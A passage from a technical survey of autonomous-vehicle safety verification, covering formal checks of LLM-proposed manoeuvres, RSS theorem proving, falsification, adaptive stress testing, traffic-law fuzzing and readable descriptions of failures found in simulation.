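Because the check treats the planner as a black box, it also works when a language model chooses the manoeuvre. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) has a language model rank three combinations of a speed action and a lane action, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". The software translates each combination into a temporal-logic formula and can add formalised traffic rules, including the safe-distance rule from the German motorway study. It then calculates which states the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other road users. If no such states remain at some point, it rejects the combination and tries the next one. If all three fail, the vehicle carries out a fallback.

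In one example, a car approaches a German junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o, a 2024 model, first suggests accelerating into the right lane, then moving there at the same speed. Both fail because of the vehicle ahead. Its third suggestion, slowing down in the same lane, passes the collision check but fails once the software also checks the traffic rules. The car is already going too fast to restore the safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so the car falls back to an emergency stop.

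The team then tested the system on a simulated motorway against DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model but without a formal check. They used three traffic settings, with 30 six-second runs in each. The ranges below cover the three settings.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Steps with no collision or broken rule (of 30) | Steps spent on fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | none available |
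| SANDRA, most likely motion of others | 73–83% | 11–15 | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 20 | 25–26% |
| SANDRA, all modelled motions of others | 100% | 13–17 | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 20–21 | 26–27% |

The system avoided every collision only when it considered all the motions in its model. A formal check against only the most likely motion proves little when another driver does something unlikely. Adding traffic rules made the car brake much more often and shortened the distance it covered by 16 to 27%. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to simulations that started with the car already too close to the one ahead. Even the most careful version broke a rule in about a third of the steps, often by braking unnecessarily, so "provably safe" here does not mean the car obeyed every rule.

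The software overestimates where other people could go, which is cautious, but it also overestimates where the ego vehicle could go. An empty set for the ego vehicle therefore proves that an action is impossible, but if the set isn't empty, a planner still has to find a drivable path within it to show that the car can carry out the action.

On average, the check took 0.03 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to respond. Checking all twelve possible combinations was also faster than querying GPT-4o. A newer model might make better or faster choices, but the safety guarantee would still come from the check.

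### Theorem proving and the RSS argument

Reachability analysis must be repeated for every new plan, whereas *theorem proving* establishes a general result once. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a person guides the proof and a computer checks each step. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) explains that Isabelle constructs every theorem from a small core of trusted rules, so it does not accept a proof with a faulty step. Guiding the proof takes human effort, and *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, considers such tools generally harder to master than other formal methods.

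*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the RSS rules for two cars in one lane. In each cycle of the model, if the gap is at least the RSS distance, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If the gap is shorter, the rear car must brake. The cars then move for at most the response time before the next cycle begins.

The proof depends on a statement that stays true every time round the loop, called a *loop invariant*. Here it is that the rear car is behind the front car, and would also stop behind it if both braked now:

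x_r + v_r² / (2 b_r) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2 b_f)

In this formula, x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars, and the other symbols are those of the RSS formula. If the gap is safe, the invariant still holds after one more response time, because the RSS distance allows for the worst that both cars can do in that time. If the gap is too short, the rear car brakes at b_r or harder, so its stopping point cannot move forward. The front car brakes at b_f or less, so its stopping point cannot move back. In either case, the rear car stays behind the front car.

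In the earlier example, with both cars at 20 m/s and a safe gap of 43 metres, the worst case ends with the rear car stopped right at the front car's bumper. Strauss and Mitsch also prove that the cars could collide with any smaller gap, so a shorter distance can be justified only by changing the assumptions.

The same reasoning supports a bolder claim about RSS, that nobody collides if everyone follows it. In a line of traffic, every car but the first is the rear car of some pair. A car that brakes for the one ahead still brakes no harder than the car behind has allowed for, so the proof applies to each pair in turn. For two cars driving towards each other in one lane, Strauss and Mitsch prove a similar result in which both must brake. The argument needs these premises:

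- Every pair of cars starts with a safe gap, and nobody cuts in so closely that braking can no longer help.
- The rear car responds in time, accelerates no more than assumed before then, and can always brake at b_r or harder.
- The front car never slows down faster than b_f. This excludes a car that hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly.
- Each driver or computer knows the gap and both speeds correctly.
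- The cars move only along the lane, and their motion follows simple equations that leave out tyre friction.

Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to future work, so their proof does not cover lane changes. Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it relies on other road users following common-sense rules. Their own guarantee relies on other road users following traffic law, which is more precise, but people break it too.

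### When a premise fails

In the pedestrian example, the check accepted the plan because a pedestrian moving at no more than 2 m/s could not reach the car's path in less than 2.25 seconds. The proof is correct under that assumption, but a pedestrian running at 3 m/s reaches the path after 1.5 seconds. The front bumper arrives 0.05 seconds later, and the car hits them. The car would avoid the collision if it started its emergency stop as soon as the pedestrian began to run. If it starts the stop a quarter of a second later, it still hits them at about 4.5 m/s.

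Engineers could raise the limit, but the car would then brake for many more people. At the last moment when it can still stop, the car needs 2.07 seconds to get past. With a limit of 2 m/s, it must brake for anyone within 4.1 metres of its path. The distance rises to 6.2 metres with a limit of 3 m/s, and to 16.6 metres with a limit of 8 m/s, which allows for a sprinter. On most city streets, that last distance would include people on both pavements.

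The model can leave out behaviour that traffic law forbids, which helps keep the car moving. By default, Pek's model excludes pedestrians who cross in front of passing cars. In the Munich scenario with the distracted pedestrian, the fallback worked because the researchers had lifted this restriction beforehand. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to lift it, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the module recognises people about to break the law. If the module misses someone, the car may hit them and still satisfy the definition of legal safety.

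Pek and Althoff also assume that the sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it comes into view. The check can allow for an error in a pedestrian's position by enlarging the circle, but it does not include a circle for a pedestrian the sensors miss.

A monitor can detect some broken premises during the drive. Strauss and Mitsch use their proof to derive a monitor that compares the cars' actual behaviour with the model. In a simulation with a faulty controller, it raised an alarm when the rear car kept accelerating after it should have started to brake. Braking at that moment would still have prevented the crash. But an alarm can come too late, for example when the front car has already hit the tree.

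### Learned driving systems

None of these proofs covers a complete system that learns to turn camera images into steering and braking. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) found few attempts to verify the safety of deep neural networks. One of them searched a region around a given input for changes that would make a network misclassify it. Such a result applies only to that region and doesn't show how the car will drive over the next few seconds.

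One obstacle is the size of the networks, since a proof may have to account for millions of learned numbers and for how each decision changes the next image. Better automated provers and faster computers could help with this, but not with the second obstacle. As the same survey points out, a proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do. "Brake for pedestrians" is exact only if someone can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian, in any weather, clothing or posture. Engineers train networks for this task because nobody has managed to write such a definition. They could instead prove a property of a simulator that generates the images, but the result would depend on how closely the simulator resembles the street.

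Online verification checks only the manoeuvres that a learned planner proposes, so engineers don't have to prove the planner itself correct. But in most cars the list of objects used for that check also comes from a neural network. Engineers have to test the whole system to find out how often that list is wrong and what the car does when it is.

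## Searching simulation for violations

Engineers usually look for such failures in simulation first, where they can run thousands of drives and control everything around the car. Choosing the drives at random wastes most of them, because a reasonably good system passes nearly every one. A search uses the result of each drive to choose the next, in a loop of four steps:

1. Choose the disturbances, such as when and how hard the car in front brakes.
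2. Simulate the drive and record the trace.
3. Calculate how robustly the trace satisfies the specification.
4. Use that score to choose new disturbances.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres behind another car, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rule is that the gap never drops below 2 metres. The ego vehicle reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s². The tester varies only how hard the front car brakes to a stop.

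| Front car's braking | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 10.0 m | +8.0 |
| 7 m/s² | 5.2 m | +3.2 |
| 8 m/s² | 1.7 m | −0.3 |

A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first two drives. Because the score falls from the first to the second, the search tests harder braking and finds a violation on the third drive.

Real searches are much larger. Ten possible disturbances at each of 50 timesteps give 10⁵⁰ sequences. Stanford AI Lab describes several ways to explore them. Optimisation methods, such as genetic algorithms, adjust a whole sequence at once. Path-planning methods build the sequence step by step and steer towards situations the search has not yet visited. One such method found adaptive cruise control failures that depended on complicated movements by the car in front, which random sampling would rarely produce. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose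 each disturbance based on the current situation.

### Robustness-guided falsification

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) applied this loop to a simulated car whose perception software included neural networks. They varied the scenario and ran perception, planning and control together, so the score reflected what the car did. Much earlier work had instead looked for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, but such an error may not affect how the car drives.

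The team searched for the trace whose robustness is closest to zero, which they call a *glancing* case. For a rule against collisions, this might be a collision at very low speed, whereas the more obvious target, the trace with the lowest robustness, would be the most violent crash. Glancing cases show designers where acceptable behaviour ends. In the example above, the boundary lies just below 8 m/s².

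A score is less useful for settings such as the colour of a car, which have no natural order. For these, the researchers used *covering arrays*, short lists of tests that include every combination of values for any two settings, or any three or four. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. Studies of conventional software found that combinations of two to four settings expose more than 90% of failures. These tests can still miss a fault that occurs only when five settings have particular values, so the researchers recommend adding other tests, such as random ones.

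### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can return a failure that will almost never happen. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. It treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Here the program controls the environment, and its actions are the disturbances. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give this reward for each step:

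| Situation after the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system has failed | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | −α − β f(s) |
| Neither | −g(a) − η h(s) |

In this table, α is a large penalty, such as 10,000, and g(a) is the cost of disturbance *a*, which is higher for unlikely disturbances. The terms f(s) and h(s) are optional hints based on the situation *s*, with weights β and η. A common choice for f(s) is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, which rewards early attempts for getting close.

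If g(a) is minus the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's likelihood. In the toy junction from the first section, the collision with one hard braking scores about −7.1, and the one with two moderate brakings scores −9.4. An uneventful drive scores about −10,000. The program therefore ranks any failure above none, and a likely failure above an unlikely one. The hint f(s) applies only to drives without a failure, so it cannot change which failure scores highest, but h(s) can change this.

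*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. At each step, a search program chose each pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, along with four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The program soon exploited a weakness in the driving model, which ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulation steps.

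Their cost for each disturbance, log(1 + M), was only a stand-in for probability, where M measures how far the disturbance is from the average. In their bell-curve model of pedestrians, one disturbance with M = 4 is as likely as four in a row with M = 2, but the single disturbance has a cost of 1.6 and the four have a total cost of 4.4. Their search therefore favoured one violent movement over several mild ones of equal likelihood. Even with a cost that matches probability exactly, the search may return a failure that is not the most likely one.

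The method came from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system and adds a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. The same comparison would help an engineer check whether a software update has made a car worse.

### Scenic, VerifAI and a test track

Scenario languages let testers specify what the search may vary. The toolkit VerifAI picks drives from a program in Scenic, the language introduced in the first section, then runs and scores them and records the failures. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) used VerifAI and Scenic to test software that predicts other drivers' movements. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) continues this work with another language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, which it combines with logic programming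 and runtime monitoring.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked whether failures found in simulation also happen to a real car. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The rule required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Of 1,294 simulated drives, 2% broke it.

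The team then repeated seven of the tests at a track in California, with a real car running the open-source driving software Apollo and a dummy on a motorised platform. They chose two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failures, and two that had passed and were surrounded by other passes.

| Result in simulation | Smallest simulated distance | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule |
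|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1.91–2.23 m | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, close to failures | 4.05–5.85 m | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, surrounded by passes | 5.45–5.95 m | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures therefore recurred in 62.5% of their track runs, including one collision with the dummy, and simulated passes recurred in 93.3% of theirs. Both figures are rough because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the true rates could be anywhere from 24% to 91% for failures and from 68% to nearly 100% for passes, but repeats of the same test are not fully independent. Even so, tests picked at random from a pool with 2% failures would have been much less likely to expose a problem. This matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

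The one simulated pass that became a failure on the track had a simulated distance of 5.85 metres, which was greater than the distance in one of the supposedly safest tests. The risk was not apparent from its robustness score, but it was from the failures of similar drives. A tester choosing drives for the track should therefore look at the results of similar drives as well as each drive's own score.

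The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, so its failures are weak evidence about current systems. The measured gap between simulation and road is more useful. Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the pedestrian timings from the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight slope. The researchers conclude that the simulation was good enough for finding useful tests but not for guaranteeing anything about the real car.

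### Fuzzing against traffic law

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program many altered inputs to make it fail. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used it in *LawBreaker* to look for violations of Chinese traffic law. They wrote the laws as STL formulas from the driver's point of view, with terms such as "traffic light ahead", so that the same formula works on any map.

A law can be broken in several ways, and LawBreaker looks for each one separately. The rule "whenever a or b is true, c must be true" has two possible violations, a without c and b without c. The testable laws had 82 possible violations in total. For each violation not yet found, a genetic algorithm keeps the drive that came closest to committing it, then alters and combines the kept drives to create new ones. Once it finds a violation, it stops searching for that one.

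Two versions of Apollo broke 14 of the laws. The comparison put each version through 5,040 drives. Apollo 5.0 broke a law and had an accident in 77 of them (1.5%), and Apollo 6.0 did so in 96 (1.9%). The researchers attribute the difference to deep learning in the newer version, which made it drive more aggressively. Their search also found offences that a test for collisions would miss, such as driving fast in heavy rain or fog.

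Averaged over three scenarios and both versions, the search found about 23 of the 82 violations per run, only slightly more than the 20 found with randomly generated drives. Many of the violations it did not find were probably impossible in those scenarios. The team gave Apollo the true positions of nearby objects instead of simulated sensor data, so the results apply to its planning and not its perception.

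Some of the offences come from how the law was translated into a formula. Under the Chinese law, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green, but the formula requires a car near the junction to start moving within 2 time units if nobody has priority. A car that waits too long therefore violates the formula, even though the law only permits it to go. Sun and colleagues reasonably list such cases as inefficient driving, but a tester should read the formula before reporting an offence.

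### Specifying the attacker and the response

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) generate the dangerous vehicle, which they call the attacker, together with a response that avoids it. They start from ordinary traffic, either recorded or sampled from a model trained on recordings, and a planner supplies the ego vehicle's path. Earlier generators of this kind usually combined all their goals in one weighted sum, so they could meet the goal "the ego vehicle stays safe" by moving the attacker out of the way, which cancelled the attack.

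To prevent this, each clause of the specification names the one vehicle that it may change and the vehicles that it may only observe. A simplified specification for a car that brakes suddenly looks like this:

| Clause | May change | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | front car | Starting 0.8 to 2 s into the drive, it brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for 1 s, so that the ego vehicle would hit it without reacting. |
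| Observation | front car | The attack becomes visible once the front car has braked harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 s. |
| Response | ego vehicle | From 0.6 s after that, it stays behind the front car, in its lane and on the road. |

A language model drafts the specification from a description in plain English. A type checker then looks for errors, such as a clause with the wrong owner, an attack that the original traffic already contains, or a physically impossible acceleration. It also rejects any clause that would let the ego vehicle react too early. For example, it rejects "Always keep clear of the attacker", because the ego vehicle could start braking before the attack was visible, but accepts "Keep clear from 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible". The language model gets up to three chances to fix its errors.

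The solver first changes the attacker's path as little as possible while the ego vehicle follows its original path. It then holds the attacker's new path fixed and works out the ego vehicle's response. Finally, a monitor checks every clause and accepts or rejects the result.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with a weighted sum tuned separately for each scenario type, using 400 attempts at sudden braking and cut-ins. Separate checks that shared no code with the specification judged 71% of their scenarios valid, compared with 57% for the weighted sum, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 18). When clauses could change any vehicle, the rate fell to 1%. When the solver handled both vehicles at once, the rate fell only to 66%, but the attacker began to chase the ego vehicle as it responded. In 41% of cut-ins, the attacker's path would then have led to a collision with an ego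 vehicle that did not react, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

The monitor accepted 204 scenarios, of which 203 passed the separate checks, but it was strict and also rejected 81 that would have passed. A tester who kept only the accepted scenarios would get a usable one from 51% of attempts. The weighted sum produced more scenarios, but 43% of them were invalid and it did not indicate which.

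These rates come from specifications the researchers prepared themselves. When six language models drafted specifications for a wider range of scenarios, only 152 of 698 attempts were valid. When the same models wrote a weighted objective as program code instead, 100 attempts were valid. The comparison the team had planned in advance was less clear, with a difference of 0.04 and an interval from −0.08 to 0.14. The type checker did help, since 15 of the 111 first drafts it rejected produced valid scenarios after repair, compared with 3 that would have done so without repair.

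The US road safety agency NHTSA lists 37 types of situation that lead to crashes. The public data contained the vehicles and roads for 16 of these. The full process produced at least one valid scenario for 11, which together account for 47% of crashes. This is a lenient measure of coverage, since four of the 11 types had only one valid attempt.

Two learned planners failed more often on the generated scenarios than on the original traffic. On scenes from the nuScenes dataset, one planner's failure rate rose from 0% to 6% and the other's from 2% to 17%. Most of the sudden-braking scenarios were mild because the solver makes the smallest change that satisfies the specification. Half of those from nuScenes needed braking of 0.5 m/s² or less. Raising a severity constant in the cut-in specification increased the second planner's failure rate from 9% to 58% on the same cases. These rates depend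 on how hard the tester makes the scenarios, so they don't estimate how often the planner would fail on the road.

The researchers also used the scenarios as extra training data for the first planner. They then tested it on 616 other dangerous scenarios and on the original traffic used to make those scenarios.

| Added training data | Failures in dangerous scenarios | Change in distance covered in ordinary traffic |
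|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Original traffic, without attacks | 40.5% | +1.3 points |
| Generated scenarios | 34.0% | −1.1 points |
| The same, responding with a 1.5 s headway | 26.7% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with harder braking attacks | 24.2% | −4.2 points |
| Weighted sum, 1 s headway | 28.2% | −2.6 points |
| Weighted sum, 1.5 s headway | 21.7% | −4.5 points |

The last column is a share of the distance a human driver covered. The planner learned from the ego vehicle's response in each scenario, and the distance the vehicle kept mattered more than how the team had generated the attack. The weighted sum produced fewer valid scenarios, but the planner trained on them failed less often, partly because the ego vehicle kept its distance from the start, which taught the planner to be cautious before any attack. With both methods, a longer headway made the planner safer and slower.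 The comparison with the planner trained without added data is somewhat unfair, because the team chose test scenarios in which that planner or the original one had failed or come close to failing. This does not affect comparisons among planners trained on generated scenarios.

### How a search goes wrong

A search finds the failures that score best under its reward, which may not be useful to an engineer. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the standard reward mostly led to collisions in which the car had done nothing wrong. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules in more than a set share of timesteps. Every failure the search then found involved improper driving, usually for over a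 quarter of the drive. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

To check whether a crash was avoidable, the tester can replay it with the same disturbances but replace the ego vehicle's reaction with simple braking that starts a short delay after the danger becomes visible. This braking avoided the crash in all 284 valid scenarios from Zeng and colleagues, and none needed more than 2 m/s² of deceleration. If braking does not avoid the crash, the tester should also replay it at a lower approach speed, because the car may have been driving too fast for its surroundings. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car, 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. With the braking limits from the previous section, the car needs 15.5 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid the child. At 5 m/s it would need only 4.6 metres.

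Opponents can also behave in ways that real people never would. Adaptive stress testing discourages this, but only to the extent that its probability model describes people accurately. A more direct check compares the opponents' movements with recorded traffic. Zeng and colleagues measured how far the accelerations in one set of drives would have to shift, on average, to match those in another. On nuScenes, two random halves of the recordings differed by 0.15 m/s², the original attackers differed from the recordings by 0.47 m/s², and the finished attackers by 0.89 m/s². Attacks are not typical driving, so some difference is inevitable, but a very large one suggests that the opponent is unrealistic.

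Another option is to make opponents follow traffic rules. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (Meng and Fan, 2025) generates traffic that obeys STL rules with limits fitted to recorded driving. But real drivers often break the law, as the German motorway recordings showed, so a search whose opponents always obey it would miss much ordinary bad driving.

Repetition is harder to notice, because a long list of failures looks like progress. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the standard reward mostly produced one scenario, in which the front car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. Corso, Du and colleagues added a bonus for each new failure, based on its path's average distance from those of failures already found. But distance alone is an imperfect guide. On the California track, three runs of the same test broke the rule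 for two different reasons. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other two its planner kept switching between yielding and going. Testers should therefore count failures by the clause broken and the component at fault as well as by path. The next section covers readable descriptions of groups of failures, which can help with this.

Robustness can also be misleading when a rule combines quantities on different scales. Suppose the rule is "stay at least 0.5 metres from the lane edge and drive at no more than 50 km/h", and the car is 0.9 metres from the edge. If a disturbance makes the car speed up from 30 to 48 km/h, the speed margin shrinks from 20 to 2, but the robustness stays at 0.4 because "and" takes the smaller margin. The search therefore has no indication that the car has almost broken the speed limit. If each margin is divided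 by a typical range, say 1 metre and 50 km/h, the score at 48 km/h is 0.04 instead of 0.4. Corso and colleagues note in their survey that the range is not always known in advance, and describe a method that scores each quantity separately and chooses which one to pursue in each round. The tester can also record which clause determined the score in each drive, and should search separately for violations of any clause that never did.

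Finally, the failure may come from the simulator. A delay in passing data between the simulator and the driving software can make a car brake late. Sun and colleagues reran each reported problem at least three times, which catches random delays but not errors that recur every time, such as a badly modelled slope. Fremont and colleagues found that identical simulations could produce noticeably different drives. Their simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Testers should therefore report how many reruns failed, then repeat the drive with slightly different settings and, if possible, in a second simulator. They should also run some passing drives on the track, as well as the failures, because one of the California tests that passed in simulation broke the rule on the track.

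## Describing groups of failures in readable formulas

A search for failures can produce hundreds of failing drives, many of which repeat the same failure with slightly different numbers. A *failure description* is a short formula that matches a group of failures, such as "the oncoming car signals a turn and then drives straight on". Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, argues that sampling methods supply examples of failures without a high-level description.

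### Searching for formulas instead of drives

Corso and Kochenderfer search for an STL formula φ about the disturbances. Every trajectory that satisfies φ should cause a failure, and these trajectories should be as likely as possible:

maximise over φ: average of p(x) over trajectories x that satisfy φ, subject to x ∈ E

In practice, the search relaxes the condition that every trajectory matching a formula must cause a failure. A trajectory x scores its likelihood, p(x), if it causes a failure and zero if it does not. A formula's score is the average over a sample of the trajectories that match it, so a formula can get the highest score even if many of those trajectories are harmless.

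The toy junction from the first section shows what this score favours. It had two collisions, one after hard braking at step 3 and a rarer one after moderate braking at steps 3 and 4.

| Description | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hard braking at step 3 | 0.00065 |
| Moderate braking at steps 3 and 4 | 0.00007 |
| Either of these | 0.00059 |

The third description matches both collisions, but it scores lower than the first because the rarer collision lowers the average. The method is therefore a readable form of most likely failure analysis, and it is not enough for an engineer who wants to find every kind of failure.

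The algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random formulas from the grammar, none more than 10 levels deep.
2. Turn each formula into constraints on the disturbances at particular timesteps.
3. Draw trajectories that meet the constraints from the probability model, and simulate them.
4. Give each formula its average score.
5. Create a new generation by copying a good formula (probability 0.3), combining two (0.3) or mutating one (0.4), then return to step 2. Stop after 30 generations.

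The second step saves a great deal of computing time. Corso and Kochenderfer generate matching trajectories by working down through the formula and constraining as little as possible. It would be simpler to draw trajectories at random and discard those that don't match, but if a formula requires two independent events that each have a probability of 0.001, finding one match would take a million draws on average.

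| To make this true | Constrain |
|---|---|
| A and B | both A and B |
| A or B | one of them, chosen at random |
| always A, within a window | A at every step in the window |
| eventually A, within a window | A at one step in the window, chosen at random |

For "eventually the other car brakes hard", the algorithm might pick step 4, force hard braking there, and draw everything else from the probability model. The same approach works for continuous quantities, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. The researchers model it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and draw curves that stay within the limits.

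Choosing randomly between the options in an "or" can distort the results. Suppose a formula contains "moderate or hard braking", and the algorithm picks each option equally often. Hard braking then makes up half of the sample, although it is ten times rarer than moderate braking in the junction model. The failure rate measured in this sample may therefore differ from the rate among matching drives in traffic.

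The score also doesn't reward near misses. If none of the first 1,000 formulas produces a failure, they all score zero, so the scores can't guide the search. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes a score that, like the one in adaptive stress testing, can also reward near misses.

### The left-turn results

Corso and Kochenderfer tested the method on a simple rule-based driving model. In the first scenario, the ego vehicle is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It predicts the other car's behaviour from that car's turn signal and the right-of-way rules. The baseline was importance sampling, which draws unusual disturbances more often than they occur under the probability model, in this case by choosing uniformly among the seven possible disturbances.

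| Oncoming car at the start | Normal behaviour of the ego vehicle | Description found | Failure rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 m from the junction, 10 m/s | turns first | The car accelerates hard in the first two timesteps. | 0.968 | 0.008 |
| 29 m, 20 m/s | waits | The car toggles its turn signal in the first timestep. | 0.994 | – |
| 43 m, 29 m/s | waits | In each of the first two timesteps, the car toggles its signal or brakes hard. | 0.164 | 0.0018 |

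The baseline entry for the second case is left blank because the published figure is greater than 1, so it cannot be a rate.

The second description is the most useful. The ego vehicle detects the signal, predicts that the other car will turn, and pulls out in front of it. Any driver would recognise the mistake, and an engineer knows which part of the software to change.

In the first description, hard acceleration means only an extra 3 m/s² for 0.36 seconds, which moves the oncoming car about 2 metres further by the time of the crash. The ego vehicle must therefore have been turning with less than about 2 metres to spare. A better diagnosis would be that the ego vehicle leaves too small a margin when it turns, but the search cannot produce this because its formulas refer only to disturbances.

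The third description is poor because five out of six drives that match it end safely. It covers four combinations, including one in which the other car turns its signal on and then immediately off. Some of these combinations may fail far more often than others, which an engineer could check by simulating each separately.

The comparison with the baseline does not count the simulated drives needed for the search. Thirty generations of 1,000 formulas require about 30,000 evaluations, each with several drives. At the baseline's failure rate of 0.8%, 30,000 drives would already produce about 240 failures. Searching for a description becomes worthwhile if the engineer needs many more examples of the same failure, or needs to understand it.

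### What "likelihood" means in these results

The results table also gives a "likelihood" for each set of failures, between 0.75 and 0.82 for the descriptions and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the baseline. The paper's text calls the same figure an "average disturbance probability", and the numbers fit an average per timestep, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the failures are common.

In the first case, the crash comes after 1.98 seconds, or 11 timesteps. Two of these contain a hard acceleration with a probability of 0.001. The disturbances at the other nine have an average probability of about 0.95, so the average over all 11 is 0.78, as shown in the table. The baseline chooses uniformly among seven disturbances whose probabilities add up to 1, so its average is one seventh, or 0.14.

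The likelihood of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities, not their average. Two hard accelerations have a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, so they occur in one in a million encounters. The false turn signal needs only one rare event, so its probability is one in a thousand. Under the model, the false turn signal is therefore a thousand times more common than the two hard accelerations, although the table's values of 0.82 and 0.78 make them look about equally likely.

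If the search used the same average in its score, the score penalized rare events only slightly, since each one lowers the average of an 11-step drive by less than 0.09.

### The pedestrian results

In the second scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.7 m/s from 35 metres away while a pedestrian starts to cross at 1.5 m/s. As in the crosswalk test of adaptive stress testing, the disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the car's measurement errors. The search ran twice, first with small sensor errors and then with larger ones. The description from each run had a failure rate of 1.0, compared with 0.13 and 0.08 for importance sampling.

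With small errors, the description was:

□ (a_x = 0.019 ∧ a_y = −0.026)

The formula requires the pedestrian's acceleration to have exactly these values, in m/s², at every timestep. Under a continuous probability model, any exact value has probability zero, so no real pedestrian will match the formula. With larger errors, the description fixed both accelerations and one of the measurement errors in the same way.

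The failure rate of 1.0 is less impressive than it looks because the formula describes only one path across the road, which the simulator repeated with different sensor noise. To describe a group of failures, the formula would need ranges, such as accelerations within 0.1 m/s² of these values. At any moment, a pedestrian in this model has about a 0.6% chance of being within both ranges, and the chance of staying there for the whole drive is much lower. The failure rate would also have to be measured again, because some paths within the ranges might be harmless.

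The values in the first formula are also close to zero. Over 3 seconds, they move the pedestrian only about 15 centimetres from where walking at a constant speed would take them. An engineer should simulate the constant-speed walk next. If it also ends in a collision, the right description is "the car hits a pedestrian who crosses at a constant speed", which is easier to read and more alarming. If it doesn't, the crash depends on that small deviation and may not occur outside this simulator.

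### Sorting failures that have already happened

Corso and Kochenderfer's method runs new simulations to test each formula. If an engineer already has a large set of recorded drives, a decision tree like those used in specification learning can sort them into groups, each described by the answers to the tree's questions that lead to it. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The data covered 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, each with 77 variables recorded over 50 seconds, and 863 of the encounters ended in a near-collision.

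Each question in their tree is a temporal-logic formula found by genetic programming. The search minimises

w₁ I + w₂ N

where N is the size of the formula, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the engineer chooses. I measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. If a share f of a group are near-collisions, the group contributes 2f(1 − f), which is zero for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The software can also turn formulas into stilted but clear English, such as "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding".

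One tree sorted the encounters into 16 groups, six of them near-collisions. In one of these six groups, an aircraft swerved towards the other at the last moment, which no warning system could have prevented. In another, the two aircraft received their first instructions at different times and crossed in altitude before the pilots responded, so following the instructions brought them closer together. This second group matters much more to the designers because the system's own advice contributed to the danger. Lee and colleagues report that their results informed the development of ACAS X.

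The trees were about 96% accurate on average, but a program that never predicted a near-collision would have scored 91%. The published averages imply that the trees identified about 84% of near-collisions, and that about 72% of the encounters they flagged were near-collisions. One of the six groups contained only two encounters, possibly because the formula for I gives a tiny pure group as much weight as a large one.

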